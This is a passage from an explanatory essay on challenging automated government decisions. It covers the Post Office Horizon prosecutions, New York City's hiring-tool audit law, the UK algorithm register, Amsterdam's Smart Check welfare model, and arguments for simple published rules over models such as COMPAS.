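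The change puts more of the work on the person affected. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten asks for a human review. Even if the reviewers are always right, 270 wrong refusals will remain. The law is too recent for there to be good evidence of how many people ask.

Contesting a computer's output can be much harder in a criminal court. From 1999 the Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster who ran it make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more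 of Horizon's data.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a 1984 law required prosecutors to show that it was. Parliament repealed the requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. The presumption seems reasonable for a breathalyser or a till receipt that nobody disputes. But a sub-postmaster could rarely produce evidence against Horizon, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

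A generally reliable computer can produce many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal money in another 62 cases, half of the people it flags are innocent. A court needs to know how likely it is that a particular shortfall is an error, and the presumption that the computer works properly is almost no help in working that out.

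In 2019 a High Court judge found that the Post Office's Horizon software contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The 555 claimants in this civil case could together pay for expert witnesses that a single criminal defendant could hardly have afforded. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, but it left in place the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025.

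A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that the side relying on a computer should have to disclose the computer's known errors and how they are managed. If these records raise doubts, that side would have to prove that the computer was reliable. This would have helped Misra much more than a right to an explanation, because Horizon's explanation for the missing money would have been a list of false transactions. An agency that prosecutes people using a fraud model could also benefit from the presumption that computers are reliable, although a model's estimate that someone is probably cheating is much weaker evidence than an accounting record.

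### Audits and registers that few people see

Publishing information about a whole system could help people question its general rule. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum for it.

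For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If just 40 of the 391 used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that almost half complied. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that it doesn't cover.

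A later review by the state comptroller's office suggests that the city missed violations. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The city had also been waiting for complaints and had received only two in about two years, but candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

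The British government publishes a register of algorithms that its departments use in decisions affecting the public. An entry describes what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it, which would be enough for a journalist to start questioning a threshold. Departments have had to submit entries since early 2024. But the register had only 33 entries in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, even though 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey had said they were already using AI.

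The register has grown since, but we can't tell what share of the government's algorithms it covers, because nobody has a complete list of them. Registration also doesn't give anyone the power to change a rule, so it is most useful alongside a safeguard that does, such as the American courts' power to set rules aside.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Agencies can also try to prevent unfair decisions by designing the model carefully. Amsterdam tried unusually hard to do this with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. The journalists Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

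Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, but the first version was still more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch or had a non-Western background. This can happen because other facts, such as how often someone has moved, may differ between groups.

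The developers responded by giving some past cases more weight when they trained the model. If investigators had looked harder at migrants and so found more of their mistakes, a model trained on those records would predict more mistakes by migrants. Giving less weight to some of the cases where migrants made mistakes, or more weight to their correct applications, can offset this. After the change, the groups' error rates in the tests were much closer.

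The city then tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with errors. The bias also reappeared, but now the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam stopped the project in late 2023.

Some of the reversal may have been chance, because a pilot of this size can't measure error rates precisely for small groups. If a model flags 10% of honest applicants in each of two groups, and the pilot includes 200 from each, the observed rates will differ by at least three percentage points about a third of the time. But this uncertainty was also a good reason to stop, because the city couldn't promise that the model was fair and had no gain in accuracy to justify the risk.

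Amsterdam's experience is good evidence that a model should be tested on live cases and compared with the staff it might replace. It was one model in one city, so it doesn't show that a fair welfare model is impossible.

A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check for a more basic reason. Its members questioned whether the city should use a model to look for suspicious applicants at all, which no bias test could settle. Unlike people in most of the other cases, they could raise their objection before the city adopted the rule. But the council could only advise, and the pilot went ahead.

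### Simple published rules

Smart Check was also easier to understand than many machine-learning models because it added up a separate contribution from each characteristic. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that agencies should go further and use models that people can understand directly. When a model is too complex to understand, developers often build a second, simpler model to explain its results. Rudin objects that the second model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation describes the wrong reasoning in the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know which group she is in. Such an explanation might also fail the CJEU's test, since a company has to describe the procedure it actually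 applied.

Rudin's best example is a rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these conditions is true:

- he is male and 18 to 20 years old
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- the person has more than three earlier offences.

On records from a Florida county, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, the program that scored Loomis. The courts never established how COMPAS used gender, but anyone can see how this rule uses it, and a legislator who objects can demand a different one.

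*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) reports a similar result. A formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. This is strong evidence that the complexity of COMPAS added very little accuracy. But reoffending is hard to predict with any method, which favours simple rules in this comparison. Rudin's claim is also mainly about data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. For images and text, complex models are usually much more accurate, and nobody can write a points system that summarises 100,000 public comments.

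A simple rule that is less accurate than a learned model may still leave fewer mistakes if people can correct them. Suppose a learned model decides 10,000 applications and gets about 90% right, while a published points system gets about 88% right. The learned model makes about 1,000 mistakes and the points system about 1,200. If appeals correct 20% of the learned model's mistakes, 800 remain, so the points system does better if appeals correct more than a third of its mistakes. That seems achievable when applicants can add up their own points, but it requires an appeals office that listens, which Robodebt's victims didn't have.

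Simple rules can also be unfair because they ignore so much. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) show mathematically in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, a more complex rule can be both more accurate and fairer than a simple one. For example, a points system that counts only income treats two families on $2,000 a month alike, even if one spends $900 of it on medicine. The office can add points for medical costs, but each addition makes the rule longer and harder to check.

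Publishing a rule may also help people get around it. This matters little for a hardship payment, because anyone who meets the published conditions is entitled to the money, but it matters more when a tax office chooses which returns to investigate. If the office announces that it checks deductions above $5,000, it can expect many claims just below that amount. It could instead keep the exact threshold secret, publish the factors it uses, and choose some returns at random. The random checks would show how many errors the secret rule misses and whether it wrongly selects some groups more than others.
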